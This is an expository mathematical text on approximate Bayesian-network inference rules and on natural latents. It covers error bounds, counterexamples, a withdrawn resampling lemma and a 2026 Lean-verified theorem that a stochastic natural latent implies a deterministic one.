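p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) = p(x₁,x₂) = p(x₂) p(x₁|x₂).

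The product of the factors stays the same, so the error does too. The same argument works for trees.

In the example of the message passed along a chain, the diagram error is 0.0658 bits whichever person we choose as the root, but the local errors change. In the original chain, X₃ has a local error of 0.0339 bits and X₄ has 0.0319 bits. If X₄ is the root, almost all of the diagram error is the local error of X₁.

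Re-rooting preserves the probabilities, but the arrows no longer all point from cause to effect. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an assembly line where a fault at one step causes faults at the next. If the chain is rooted at step 3, a simulation could draw the state after step 3 first, then work backwards and forwards from it.

### Joint independence

If each of n variables is independent of all the others taken together, then all of them are jointly independent. The error of the conclusion is at most the sum of the n premise errors. This follows from the earlier formula for the total correlation,

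T = I(X₂;X₁) + I(X₃;X₁X₂) + … + I(Xₙ;X₁…Xₙ₋₁),

because by decomposition each term is at most the error of the premise for that variable. The proof also works if every statement conditions on a further variable Y.

The sum has no term for X₁, and we can choose which variable comes first, so we can leave out the premise with the largest error. If three dice have premise errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits, the rule as Wentworth and Lorell state it gives a bound of 0.06 bits, but leaving out the largest error lowers the bound to 0.03 bits.

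### The Frankenstein rule

Suppose that a distribution approximately satisfies two diagrams over the same variables, and that we can order the variables so that every arrow in both diagrams points forwards. We can then build a third diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram. The third diagram's error is at most the sum of the errors of the first two.

The proof uses the shared order to measure all the local errors. A variable's local error depends only on its parents and predecessors, so it is the same in the new diagram as in the one that supplied its parents. The sum of the chosen local errors can't exceed the sum of all of them.

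The proof also gives a tighter count, which leaves out the local errors of the choices we rejected. For example, here are two diagrams for the four people passing a message. In the second, the third person listens only to the first, and the fourth listens to the first and the third.

| Variable | Parents in diagram 1 | Local error | Parents in diagram 2 | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | None | 0 | None | 0 |
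| X₂ | X₁ | 0 | X₁ | 0 |
| X₃ | X₂ | 0.0339 | X₁ | 0.3896 |
| X₄ | X₃ | 0.0319 | X₁ and X₃ | 0 |
| Total | | 0.0658 | | 0.3896 |

Taking the parents of X₃ from diagram 1 and those of X₄ from diagram 2 gives the chain with an extra arrow from X₁ to X₄. The simple rule gives an upper bound of 0.0658 + 0.3896 = 0.4554 bits on its error. Adding the errors variable by variable gives 0.0339 + 0 = 0.0339 bits, which is the exact error. The gap grows when a proof combines many diagrams, because the simple rule adds each diagram's full error even if we use only one variable's parents from it.

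All the local errors must come from the same order of the variables. Suppose that the diagram X ← Z → Y has an error of 0.1 bits. In the order Z, X, Y, the local error is 0 for X and 0.1 bits for Y. In the order Z, Y, X, it is 0.1 bits for X and 0 for Y. Adding the error for X from the first order to the error for Y from the second would wrongly give the diagram a total error of 0.

The rule itself also requires the shared order. Every distribution of two variables satisfies both A → B and B → A. Taking A's parents from the first diagram and B's from the second leaves no arrows, which would imply that A and B are independent even when they are not.

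*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* doesn't spell out that the diagrams must cover the same variables. A reader who noticed this in the comments on the post gave two ways to make diagrams match:

- To add a missing variable, draw arrows into it from all the others.
- To split a node that stands for a group, put arrows between all the members, and connect each of them to everything the group was connected to.

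Neither step adds any error. With the second, we can derive the joint independence rule from the Frankenstein rule. In the diagram that makes Xᵢ independent of the rest, we split the rest into single variables. We then take the parents of each Xᵢ from its own diagram, where it has none. In the three-bit parity example, each of the three premises has an error of 1 bit, so the simple rule gives a bound of 3 bits. Counting by variable gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is exact.

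### Factorization transfer

The next rule is that P satisfies a diagram to within ε if some distribution Q satisfies it exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε. This holds because the diagram error is the divergence of P from its own factorization along the diagram and, as we saw, no other distribution that factorizes along the diagram is closer to P.

For example, let Q describe two independent tosses of a fair coin. Suppose that under the true distribution P, the first toss lands heads 55 per cent of the time and the second matches it 60 per cent of the time. D(P‖Q) is 0.036 bits, so the tosses are independent to within 0.036 bits. The actual error is 0.029 bits, and the rest of the divergence comes from the bias of the coin, which the diagram doesn't constrain.

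The rule doesn't work with D(Q‖P). Suppose that under P, X and Y are both blank with probability 0.99 and otherwise both equal the same random 1,000-bit string. If they are always blank under Q, D(Q‖P) is only 0.0145 bits. X and Y are independent under Q, but their mutual information under P is about 10 bits.

### Stitching two diagrams together

Suppose one engineer has a model of a heating controller and another has a model of the house. The first is S → K → H, in which the thermostat reading S affects the controller's memory K, which affects the heater setting H. The second is W → S → H → B, in which the weather W affects the reading, and the heater setting affects the gas bill B. The models share S and H, and we want to join them into W → S → K → H → B.

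For this we need a further premise, that the two models' private variables interact only through the shared ones. Here the premise is (K;WB|SH). Researchers call the shared variables a *Markov blanket*. Two conditions apply to the diagrams:

- Some order of all the variables fits both diagrams.
- No shared variable has private parents in both diagrams.

In the stitched diagram, private variables keep their parents. Each shared variable takes its parents from the diagram where it has private parents, or from either diagram if it has no private parents. The stitched diagram's error is at most the sum of the errors of the two original diagrams and the blanket premise.

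For a short proof, write each of the three errors as the average of a logarithm and add them up. The joint probabilities of the variables in each model cancel. What remains contains every factor of the stitched diagram, and one leftover factor for each shared variable. The leftover factors involve only shared variables, so they form a factorization R of their joint distribution. Therefore

sum of the three errors = error of the stitched diagram + D(shared variables‖R),

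and the last term can't be negative.

In the heating example, the product of the leftover factors p(s) and p(h|s) is the joint probability of S and H, so the last term is zero and the bound is exact. If the controller model has an error of 0.01 bits, the house model 0.02 and the blanket premise 0.005, the stitched diagram has an error of 0.035 bits.

Without the blanket premise, the rule fails for the parity example. One diagram correctly represents X and Y as independent, and another correctly represents Z and Y as independent, but stitching them gives a diagram with no arrows, which has an error of 1 bit. The blanket premise (X;Z|Y) also has an error of 1 bit, so the bound again holds with equality.

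The condition on private parents matters too. Let X, Y and Z be copies of the same fair coin flip, with the diagrams X → Y and Z → Y. All three premises have error zero. If we ignored the condition and took Y's parents from the first diagram, Z would have no arrows, so the resulting diagram would represent Z as independent of X and Y, with an error of 1 bit.

The reader who explained how to match diagrams also suggested in a comment that stitching is just the Frankenstein rule applied several times. The reader showed this for Wentworth and Lorell's example and sketched the general case.

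### Bookkeeping rules and a correction

Some rules start from a single diagram. We can add an arrow or merge two variables into one node without increasing the error, as long as this doesn't create a cycle. We can also read off a d-separation without increasing the error.

The original post also included a rule that if every pair of variables in some part of a diagram is joined by an arrow, we can reorder that part in any way that doesn't create a cycle. Wentworth and Lorell later marked this rule as wrong.

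The chain A → B → C is a counterexample to the rule that the arrow between any two joined variables can be reversed. Reversing the arrow between B and C gives A → B ← C, where B is a collider and A and C must be independent. If all three variables are copies of one fair bit, the chain has error zero, but the new diagram has an error of 1 bit.

The corrected rule requires that no arrows enter the reordered part from outside. We can relax this a little. What matters is that all the variables in that part have the same parents outside it. In the example, we can first add an arrow from A to C, which is always safe. Then

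p(b|a) p(c|a,b) = p(b,c|a) = p(c|a) p(b|a,c),

so reversing the arrow between B and C leaves the error unchanged.

For a single arrow, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If only the variable at the tail has an extra parent, letting all the variables be copies of one random bit gives a counterexample. If only the variable at the head has one, as in D → C ← B, the reversal gives D → C → B. This requires (D;B|C), which fails when D and B are independent random bits and C is their parity.

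In October 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a rule that covers all the bookkeeping steps. If every distribution that factorizes exactly along G₁ also factorizes exactly along G₂, then the error of G₂ is at most the error of G₁ for every distribution.

1. Let Q be the factorization of P along G₁. The distance D(P‖Q) is the error of G₁, and by assumption Q also factorizes along G₂.
2. By factorization transfer, P satisfies G₂ to within the same error.

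We can check the condition by using d-separation to test whether G₁ implies every statement in the recursive basis of G₂. The mistaken rule fails this test because A → B → C doesn't imply (A;C). The new rule gives a better bound than applying Kenig's d-separation theorem to each statement separately. If G₁ has error ε and there are n variables, that theorem bounds the error of each of up to n − 1 statements by ε, so it bounds the sum of these errors only by (n − 1)ε. The new rule bounds the sum by ε.

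The exact implication has to hold for all distributions because we need it for Q, not just P. The rule also allows only one starting diagram. If P approximately satisfies two diagrams, its factorization along one may badly violate the other, so we can't replace P with a single nearby distribution that satisfies both.

### Steps in an exact proof that may not carry over

All the rules above have linear error bounds, so any proof that uses only these rules carries over to the approximate case. But an exact proof with diagrams can easily include a step that isn't one of these rules.

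One such step is the intersection property, which would let us conclude from the diagrams A → B → C and A → C → B that A is independent of B and C together. The Frankenstein rule doesn't allow this. In the shared order B, C, A, the variable A can take B as its parent from the first diagram or C from the second, but it can't be left without a parent because it has one in both diagrams.

The discussion of *Natural Latents The Math* contains an exact argument of this type. If every combination of values of X, Y and Z has nonzero probability, and each pair is independent given the third, then all three are jointly independent. The post calls zero probabilities "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case, and says that probabilities near zero matter in the same way in the approximate case. The noisy copies of a coin from the section on the intersection property show why. When d is 0.001, the three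 premises have errors of 0, 0.0094 and 0.0094 bits, but joint independence has an error of 1.98 bits, even though all eight combinations of values have nonzero probability.

Only some steps that use exact determinism have approximate versions. *Natural Latents* proves one such version, the *Dangly Bit Lemma*. If X determines Y to within ε, meaning H(Y|X) ≤ ε, we can add Y as a new child of X to any diagram that contains X, and the error grows by at most ε. Since Y comes last in the order, its local error is its mutual information with the other variables given X, which can't exceed H(Y|X). In the earlier table of addresses, the entropy of the town given the postcode was 0.0008 bits. If a diagram that includes the postcode has an error of 0.01 bits, adding the town as a child of the postcode gives an error of at most 0.0108 bits.

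The trouble starts if we replace Y by a function of X. Suppose that voters mark yes or no on a ballot with equal probability, and that a clerk records each ballot Y as X. With probability q, whatever the vote, the clerk can't read the ballot and writes "unclear". Then H(Y|X) = q. Let f(X) be the clerk's record with "unclear" counted as no. If q is zero, f(X) and Y are the same variable and we can swap them freely. Otherwise, f(X) is uncertain given Y, by

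H(f(X)|Y) = h(q)/2,

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. For q = 0.001 this is 0.0057 bits, almost six times q. For q = 0.000001 it is almost eleven times q. The ratio has no upper limit, so no constant works. We can avoid the problem by keeping Y in the diagrams and paying H(Y|X) whenever we use the fact that X determines it.

Other uses of determinism fail more badly, as the common part of two variables and the chain of one-time pads showed.

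### Whether a complete list of rules exists

In a review of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether we can fully classify such rules. She later suggested making the question precise by asking how hard it is to compute whether one network follows from a set of others.

If we start from a single network, d-separation determines which independence statements follow from it. David Chickering proved in 2002 that we can turn any network into any other network that follows from it by adding arrows and reversing arrows whose two ends have the same other parents. Neither move increases the error.

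No algorithm can decide in general whether two networks together imply another. Li proved this for independence statements, and every such statement is equivalent to a diagram. The diagram for (A;B|C) orders the variables with C first, then A, then B, then the rest, and has an arrow from each variable to every later one, except from variables in A to variables in B.

Any finite list of rules for combining diagrams is incomplete, and so is any infinite list that a program can generate. If such a list were complete, running through its derivations alongside a search for counterexamples would give the algorithm that Li ruled out. Kosoy had noted that if some set of basic moves generated all such inferences, and the number of moves needed could be limited, the problem would probably be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Li's theorem means that no such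 set exists.

Rules with linear error bounds also can't derive every valid implication. Any derivation from them bounds the conclusion's error by a constant times the total error of the premises, and some implications have no such constant. For example, we can write Kenig and Suciu's four premises as four diagrams that together imply the diagram for (C;D), but no sequence of rules like Wentworth and Lorell's can derive it.

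For a small problem, we can use the linear program instead of looking for a derivation. All the rules except factorization transfer, which involves a second distribution, follow from the Shannon inequalities. The linear program therefore finds every consequence of those rules, with a constant at least as good as a derivation would give.

Kosoy also asked whether the rules have an explanation in category theory, which studies how processes compose. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he had heard a Bayesian network described as a functor from a free Cartesian category to a category of probability spaces. Roughly, the graph is an abstract wiring plan, and the functor fills in the probabilities while preserving how the parts connect. Another commenter, Lorxus, thought the plan needs slightly more structure.

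Lorxus tried to derive the rules from string diagrams, in which wires represent variables and boxes represent noisy processes. By this account, the joint independence rule follows as a short lemma, and factorization transfer is so basic that the diagrams don't show it. The Frankenstein and stitching rules probably don't follow and would have to be added as assumptions. None of the comments contains a full derivation.

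Kosoy pointed out that the categorical question may have a different answer from the original one, because fewer rules might hold in every Markov category (the general setting for such string diagrams) than for ordinary probability distributions.

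## Carrying a natural-latent proof from exact to approximate

Two people can agree on every prediction about some data and still explain it with different hidden variables. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which one person's variable must be a function of the other's. Their main theorem extends from exact to approximate premises with small constants. Some related arguments don't extend this way, and one of them led to a published proof that turned out to be wrong.

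### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the observed variables and X all of them together. A latent is any variable we add to their distribution.

A latent L is a *mediator* if the observables are jointly independent given L. The mediation error of L is the total correlation of the observables given L, which equals the error of the diagram with one arrow from L to each observable. For two observables, this error is I(X₁;X₂|L).

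A latent R is *redundant* if the observables repeat the information about it. There are two versions of this condition:

- Weak redundancy means that R is independent of each Xᵢ given all the other observables. The errors are I(R;Xᵢ|the others).
- Strong redundancy means that each Xᵢ alone determines R. The errors are H(R|Xᵢ).

A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. For example, 1,000 rolls of a die are independent given its unknown bias, so the bias is a mediator. We can learn almost as much about the bias from any 999 rolls as from all 1,000, so the bias is weakly redundant. It is not strongly redundant, because we learn very little about it from a single roll. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to strongly redundant, because we can measure it in any part of the container.

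Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy with constant 1, since I(R;Xᵢ|the others) is at most H(R|Xⱼ) for any other observable Xⱼ. If H(R|X₁) is small, some function of X₁ equals R with high probability, because the best guess of R from X₁ is wrong with probability at most half of H(R|X₁) in bits. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this question open. The converse is false. For the earlier variable that was blank 99% of the time and otherwise a random 1,000-bit string, guessing "blank" is nearly always right, but the entropy is about 10 bits.

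### The mediator theorem for two observables

If L is a mediator and R is weakly redundant, then L screens R off from the observables, so that R carries no information about X beyond what L carries. With errors, this becomes

I(R;X|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(R;X₁|X₂) + I(R;X₂|X₁) + 2 × I(R;L|X).

The first three terms are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. The proof needs only the chain rule.

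1. Split the conclusion's error: I(R;X|L) = I(R;X₁|L) + I(R;X₂|LX₁).
2. For the second part, I(R;X₂|LX₁) ≤ I(R;LX₂|X₁) = I(R;X₂|X₁) + I(R;L|X).
3. For the first part, I(R;X₁|L) ≤ I(RX₂;X₁|L) = I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(R;X₁|LX₂). As in step 2, the last term is at most I(R;X₁|X₂) + I(R;L|X).

The term I(R;L|X) measures how much the two latents depend on each other given the observables. Let X₁ and L be independent fair coins, X₂ a constant and R the parity of X₁ and L. The mediation and redundancy errors are zero, but anyone who knows L can work out X₁ from R, so the conclusion's error is 1 bit. The March 2025 draft of *Natural Latents* therefore lists independence of the latents given X as a separate premise, and explains that we can always satisfy it by resampling R from its distribution given X. Resampling doesn't change the joint distribution of R and X, so the redundancy errors stay the same.

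Wentworth and Lorell originally gave a bound of 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), where ε₁ is the mediation error, ε₂ bounds each redundancy error and ε₃ is I(R;L|X). The count above gives a tighter bound of ε₁ + 2ε₂ + 2ε₃, which includes the mediation error only once.

Can we also count I(R;L|X) only once? By the chain rule,

I(R;X|L) − I(R;L|X) = I(R;X) − I(R;L).

If we expand I(R;X) in the same way, the bound with a single I(R;L|X) turns into

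I(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(X₁;X₂|R) + I(R;L).

This is the Ingleton inequality, which some distributions violate. In the original office example, let L record whether Ann is in and R whether Bob is in, and let the two observables record whether Ann is in alone and whether Bob is in alone. The mediation error is zero, the redundancy errors are 0.189 bits each, and I(R;L|X) is 0.5 bits. The conclusion's error is 1 bit, more than the 0.877 bits from adding each term once.

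Under strong redundancy we don't need the extra term at all, because

H(R|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

This inequality appeared earlier as the first step in the proof of Dougherty and colleagues' inequality. The September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* states the same bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is a limit on each redundancy error.

In that version's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂), and R records whether the first batch had more heads than tails. The mediation error is zero, and the redundancy errors are H(R|X₁) = 0 and H(R|X₂) = 0.058 bits. Doubling the larger redundancy error bounds H(R|L) by 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. The actual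 value of H(R|L) is about 0.041 bits.

The theorem guarantees that people with different models can translate some of their concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between them. If Alice's latent is also strongly redundant, Bob's latent nearly determines hers. If both latents are strongly redundant, each nearly determines the other.

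X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one, so each is a mediator. Conversely, then, if every mediator determines Alice's latent to within ε bits, X₁ and X₂ each do, so her latent is strongly redundant with errors of at most ε.

### More than two observables

For n observables and weak redundancy, the chain rule splits I(R;X|L) into n terms, one for each observable. The same steps as before bound the term for Xᵢ by

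I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ₊₁…Xₙ|LX₁…Xᵢ₋₁) + I(R;Xᵢ|the others) + I(R;L|X).

The first of these is at most the mediation error and is zero for the last observable. So I(R;X|L) is at most n − 1 times the mediation error, plus the sum of the n redundancy errors, plus n times I(R;L|X).

The factor n − 1 is unavoidable. Let the observables X be n fair bits that are independent except that their sum is even. Let L be a constant and R a copy of X. Any n − 1 of the bits determine the last, so R is weakly redundant with no error. The mediation error is n − (n − 1) = 1 bit, but the conclusion's error is H(X) = n − 1 bits.

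The same thing happens with small errors. Suppose someone draws the bits only one time in a thousand and leaves them all blank otherwise, and L records whether they were drawn. With 1,000 observables, the mediation error is 0.001 bits and the conclusion's error is 0.999 bits.

We can get rid of the factor by changing how we measure mediation. The first terms in the bound add up to

H(X|L) − [H(X₁|L, the others) + … + H(Xₙ|L, the others)],

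which information theorists call the dual total correlation. If we use it as the mediation error, its multiplier is 1 for every n. In the parity example it is n − 1 bits, the same as the conclusion's error.

Under strong redundancy, the number of observables doesn't matter, because the inequality for H(R|L) needs only two of them, and their mutual information given L is at most the mediation error of the whole set. We can choose the pair that gives the smallest bound.

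Wentworth and Lorell note that their bound for many observables grows with n. They recommend grouping the observables, such as treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500, and expect this to give much better bounds. Whether the bounds improve that much depends on the errors. Suppose we flip Carol's coin 1,000 times, let L be its true bias, and draw R from the distribution of the bias given the flips. Then the mediation error and I(R;L|X) are both zero.

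| Observables | Sum of redundancy errors | Actual I(R;X\|L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single flips | About 0.72 bits | About 0.5 bits |
| Two batches of 500 | About 1 bit | About 0.5 bits |

Each flip adds only about 0.0007 bits of information about R to the other 999, whereas a second batch of 500 flips adds half a bit to the first batch. Grouping therefore makes the bound worse here. Grouping gives a better bound when the flips have a mediation error above about 0.0003 bits, because the bound for single flips would multiply that error by 999.

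Grouping works best if we also replace the latent with a coarser one, such as whether heads are more likely than tails. Each of two large batches can nearly determine such a latent, and then the bound for strong redundancy applies.

### An exact argument that fails for approximate latents

For two observables, weak redundancy of a latent R consists of (R;X₁|X₂) and (R;X₂|X₁). These are the premises of the intersection property, so if every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ has positive probability, an exactly redundant latent is independent of the observables.

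Taken literally, this would rule out most of the examples that motivate the theory. Two thermometers in the same room could, with some tiny probability, show 10 and 20 degrees, so the temperature could not be an exact natural latent. But it can be a very good approximate one, like the latent for the noisy copies of a coin. With a deviation probability of 0.001, that latent's mediation error and both redundancy errors are below 0.01 bits, yet it carries nearly a full bit about the observables.

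A proof can't dismiss approximate natural latents just because every combination of values is possible. The bound with a positivity margin does carry over to the approximate case, so a latent with tiny errors can be informative only if some pairs of values are much rarer than others.

### Making a stochastic latent deterministic

Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent *stochastic* if it is only weakly redundant and *deterministic* if it is strongly redundant. Deterministic latents are easier to work with because two stochastic ones can carry different random noise, such as an unrelated coin flip, and so agree only on what they reveal about X. If two observables have a good stochastic latent, must they also have a good deterministic one?

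In the exact case it does. Let R be a stochastic natural latent with no error, and let J be the common part of X₁ and X₂.

1. X₁ and X₂ each determine J, so J is strongly redundant.
2. By the double Markov property, (R;X|J) holds.
3. By the chain rule, I(X₁;X₂|J) ≤ I(X₁;R|J) + I(X₁;X₂|JR). The first term is zero by step 2. The second is at most I(X₁;X₂|R), because J is a function of X₁, and this is zero because R is a mediator. So J is a mediator too.

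A single rare event can destroy J, so this proof fails when the premises hold only approximately. No proof can give a linear bound from the two redundancy premises alone, so a linear bound must also use the mediation premise. Suppose we could always find a variable W that each observable determines, and that screens R off from them, with errors at most a constant times the redundancy errors. Replacing the common part with W would then give a constant for Kenig and Suciu's four-variable implication, but no such constant exists.

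In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof. A comment there describes two sets of 200 tosses of a coin labeled with its bias. The full label is a stochastic latent, and the commenter suggests its first binary digit, which shows whether the bias is above one half, as the deterministic latent.

If all biases are equally likely, the label has a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of about 0.5 bits. Each batch nearly determines the first digit, with two redundancy errors of about 0.09 bits, but the digit leaves about 1.8 bits of mutual information between the batches. Its total error is therefore about 2 bits, twice that of the label. The first two digits together have a smaller total error, about 1.6 bits. A more detailed latent has a smaller mediation error but larger redundancy errors, so the best deterministic latent balances the two.

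### The withdrawn proof

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". It had two parts:

- Replace R by R′, drawn from the distribution of R given X₂ alone. One redundancy condition then holds exactly, and the other errors supposedly grow by at most a constant factor.
- Among latents whose errors can't all be improved at once, find one whose values fall into separate groups. The group is then a deterministic latent.

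The first part relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the lemma is false. The post now has a note that one step is invalid and that Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it.

A smoke detector shows what can go wrong. Let X₁ record whether there is a fire and X₂ whether the detector sounds. A fire occurs with probability b and always sets off the detector, and a false alarm also occurs with probability b. Let R be a copy of X₁. Then I(R;X₂|X₁) is zero, but I(R;X₁|X₂) is 2b bits, because the detector sounds with probability 2b and half of its alarms are false.

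If we redraw R from X₂ alone, R′ is a coin flip when the detector sounds and "no fire" otherwise. Someone who knows that there is no fire learns from R′ = "fire" that the detector gave a false alarm. Because false alarms are very unlikely, this gives her about log₂(1/b) bits of information. I(R′;X₂|X₁) is therefore about (b/2) × log₂(1/b), which is 2.6 times the original error for b = 10⁻³, 5.1 times for b = 10⁻⁶ and 10.1 times for b = 10⁻¹². This ratio grows slowly but without limit, so no constant multiple of the original error bounds the new one.

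In this example, drawing from X₁ instead would have avoided the problem. But if we combine two independent copies of the example and swap the roles of X₁ and X₂ in the second, drawing from either variable fails.

Unlike this resampling, the one in the mediator theorem is harmless, because it draws R from its distribution given both observables and so leaves the redundancy errors unchanged. The theorems in *Natural Latents* do not use the false lemma.

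Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, responded by instead measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so a rare event can't contribute much to it.

Gillen and Harwood also looked for another route to the original conjecture. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reports that if a latent is a function of the two observables together, its strong redundancy errors are at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds help only if each observable nearly determines the other.

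### The 2026 theorem and its limits

In August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a new proof. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function G of X₁ and X₂ such that every latent R satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|G) + H(G|X₁) + H(G|X₂) ≤ 1771 × [I(X₁;X₂|R) + I(R;X₁|X₂) + I(R;X₂|X₁)].

So the implication does have a linear error bound, although the exact proof goes through the common part.

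Lorell produced the proof with the help of AI language models and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. He has not published a prose version and had not closely studied how the proof worked when he announced it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the intended one. Some independent evidence that it is comes from a commenter who had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI before the announcement. The commenter adapted Lorell's proof to that version and ran it through a stricter checker.

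Commenters have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one reports a proof that it can't be below about 1.948. Lorell's numerical experiments suggested a true value of about 2. With a constant of 96, the total stochastic error must be at most about 0.001 bits to guarantee that G's errors add up to at most 0.1 bits. The original constant of 1771 required at most about 0.00006 bits.

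The theorem and the mediator theorem together imply that if some stochastic latent has total error e, and L is any mediator with error ε, then H(G|L) ≤ ε + 96e. The mediator theorem alone gives such a bound only for latents that are strongly redundant.

The new theorem bounds the sum of G's errors. One commenter wanted a stronger version in which G's mediation error is no larger than R's, and G's redundancy errors are at most a constant times R's. Another posted a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5, an AI model. In it, X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of X₁ that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. R equals X₁ with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise, independently of both bits.

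| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.530 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The constant's mediation error is slightly too large, and every other function of X₁ and X₂ has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times those of R. This ratio grows without limit as R reveals X₁ more rarely. The published theorem still holds because it compares total errors, which are all similar here. R can choose randomly between the two deterministic latents, but a function of X₁ and X₂ can't because it has no independent randomness.

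A commenter reports a Lean proof for more than two observables, with a constant that depends on the number of observables. The proof covers both weak redundancy and the stronger requirement that each observable alone carries all the information about the latent.

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post from May 2025, poses a related problem about redundancy without mediation. It asks whether two observables always have a deterministic redundant latent that captures all other redundant latents, up to small errors. In the exact case, the common part is such a latent. According to the post, a solution with good enough error bounds would also settle the stochastic-to-deterministic question. The 2026 theorem does not obviously solve the bounty problem, since its bound is useful only when some latent is close to being a mediator.
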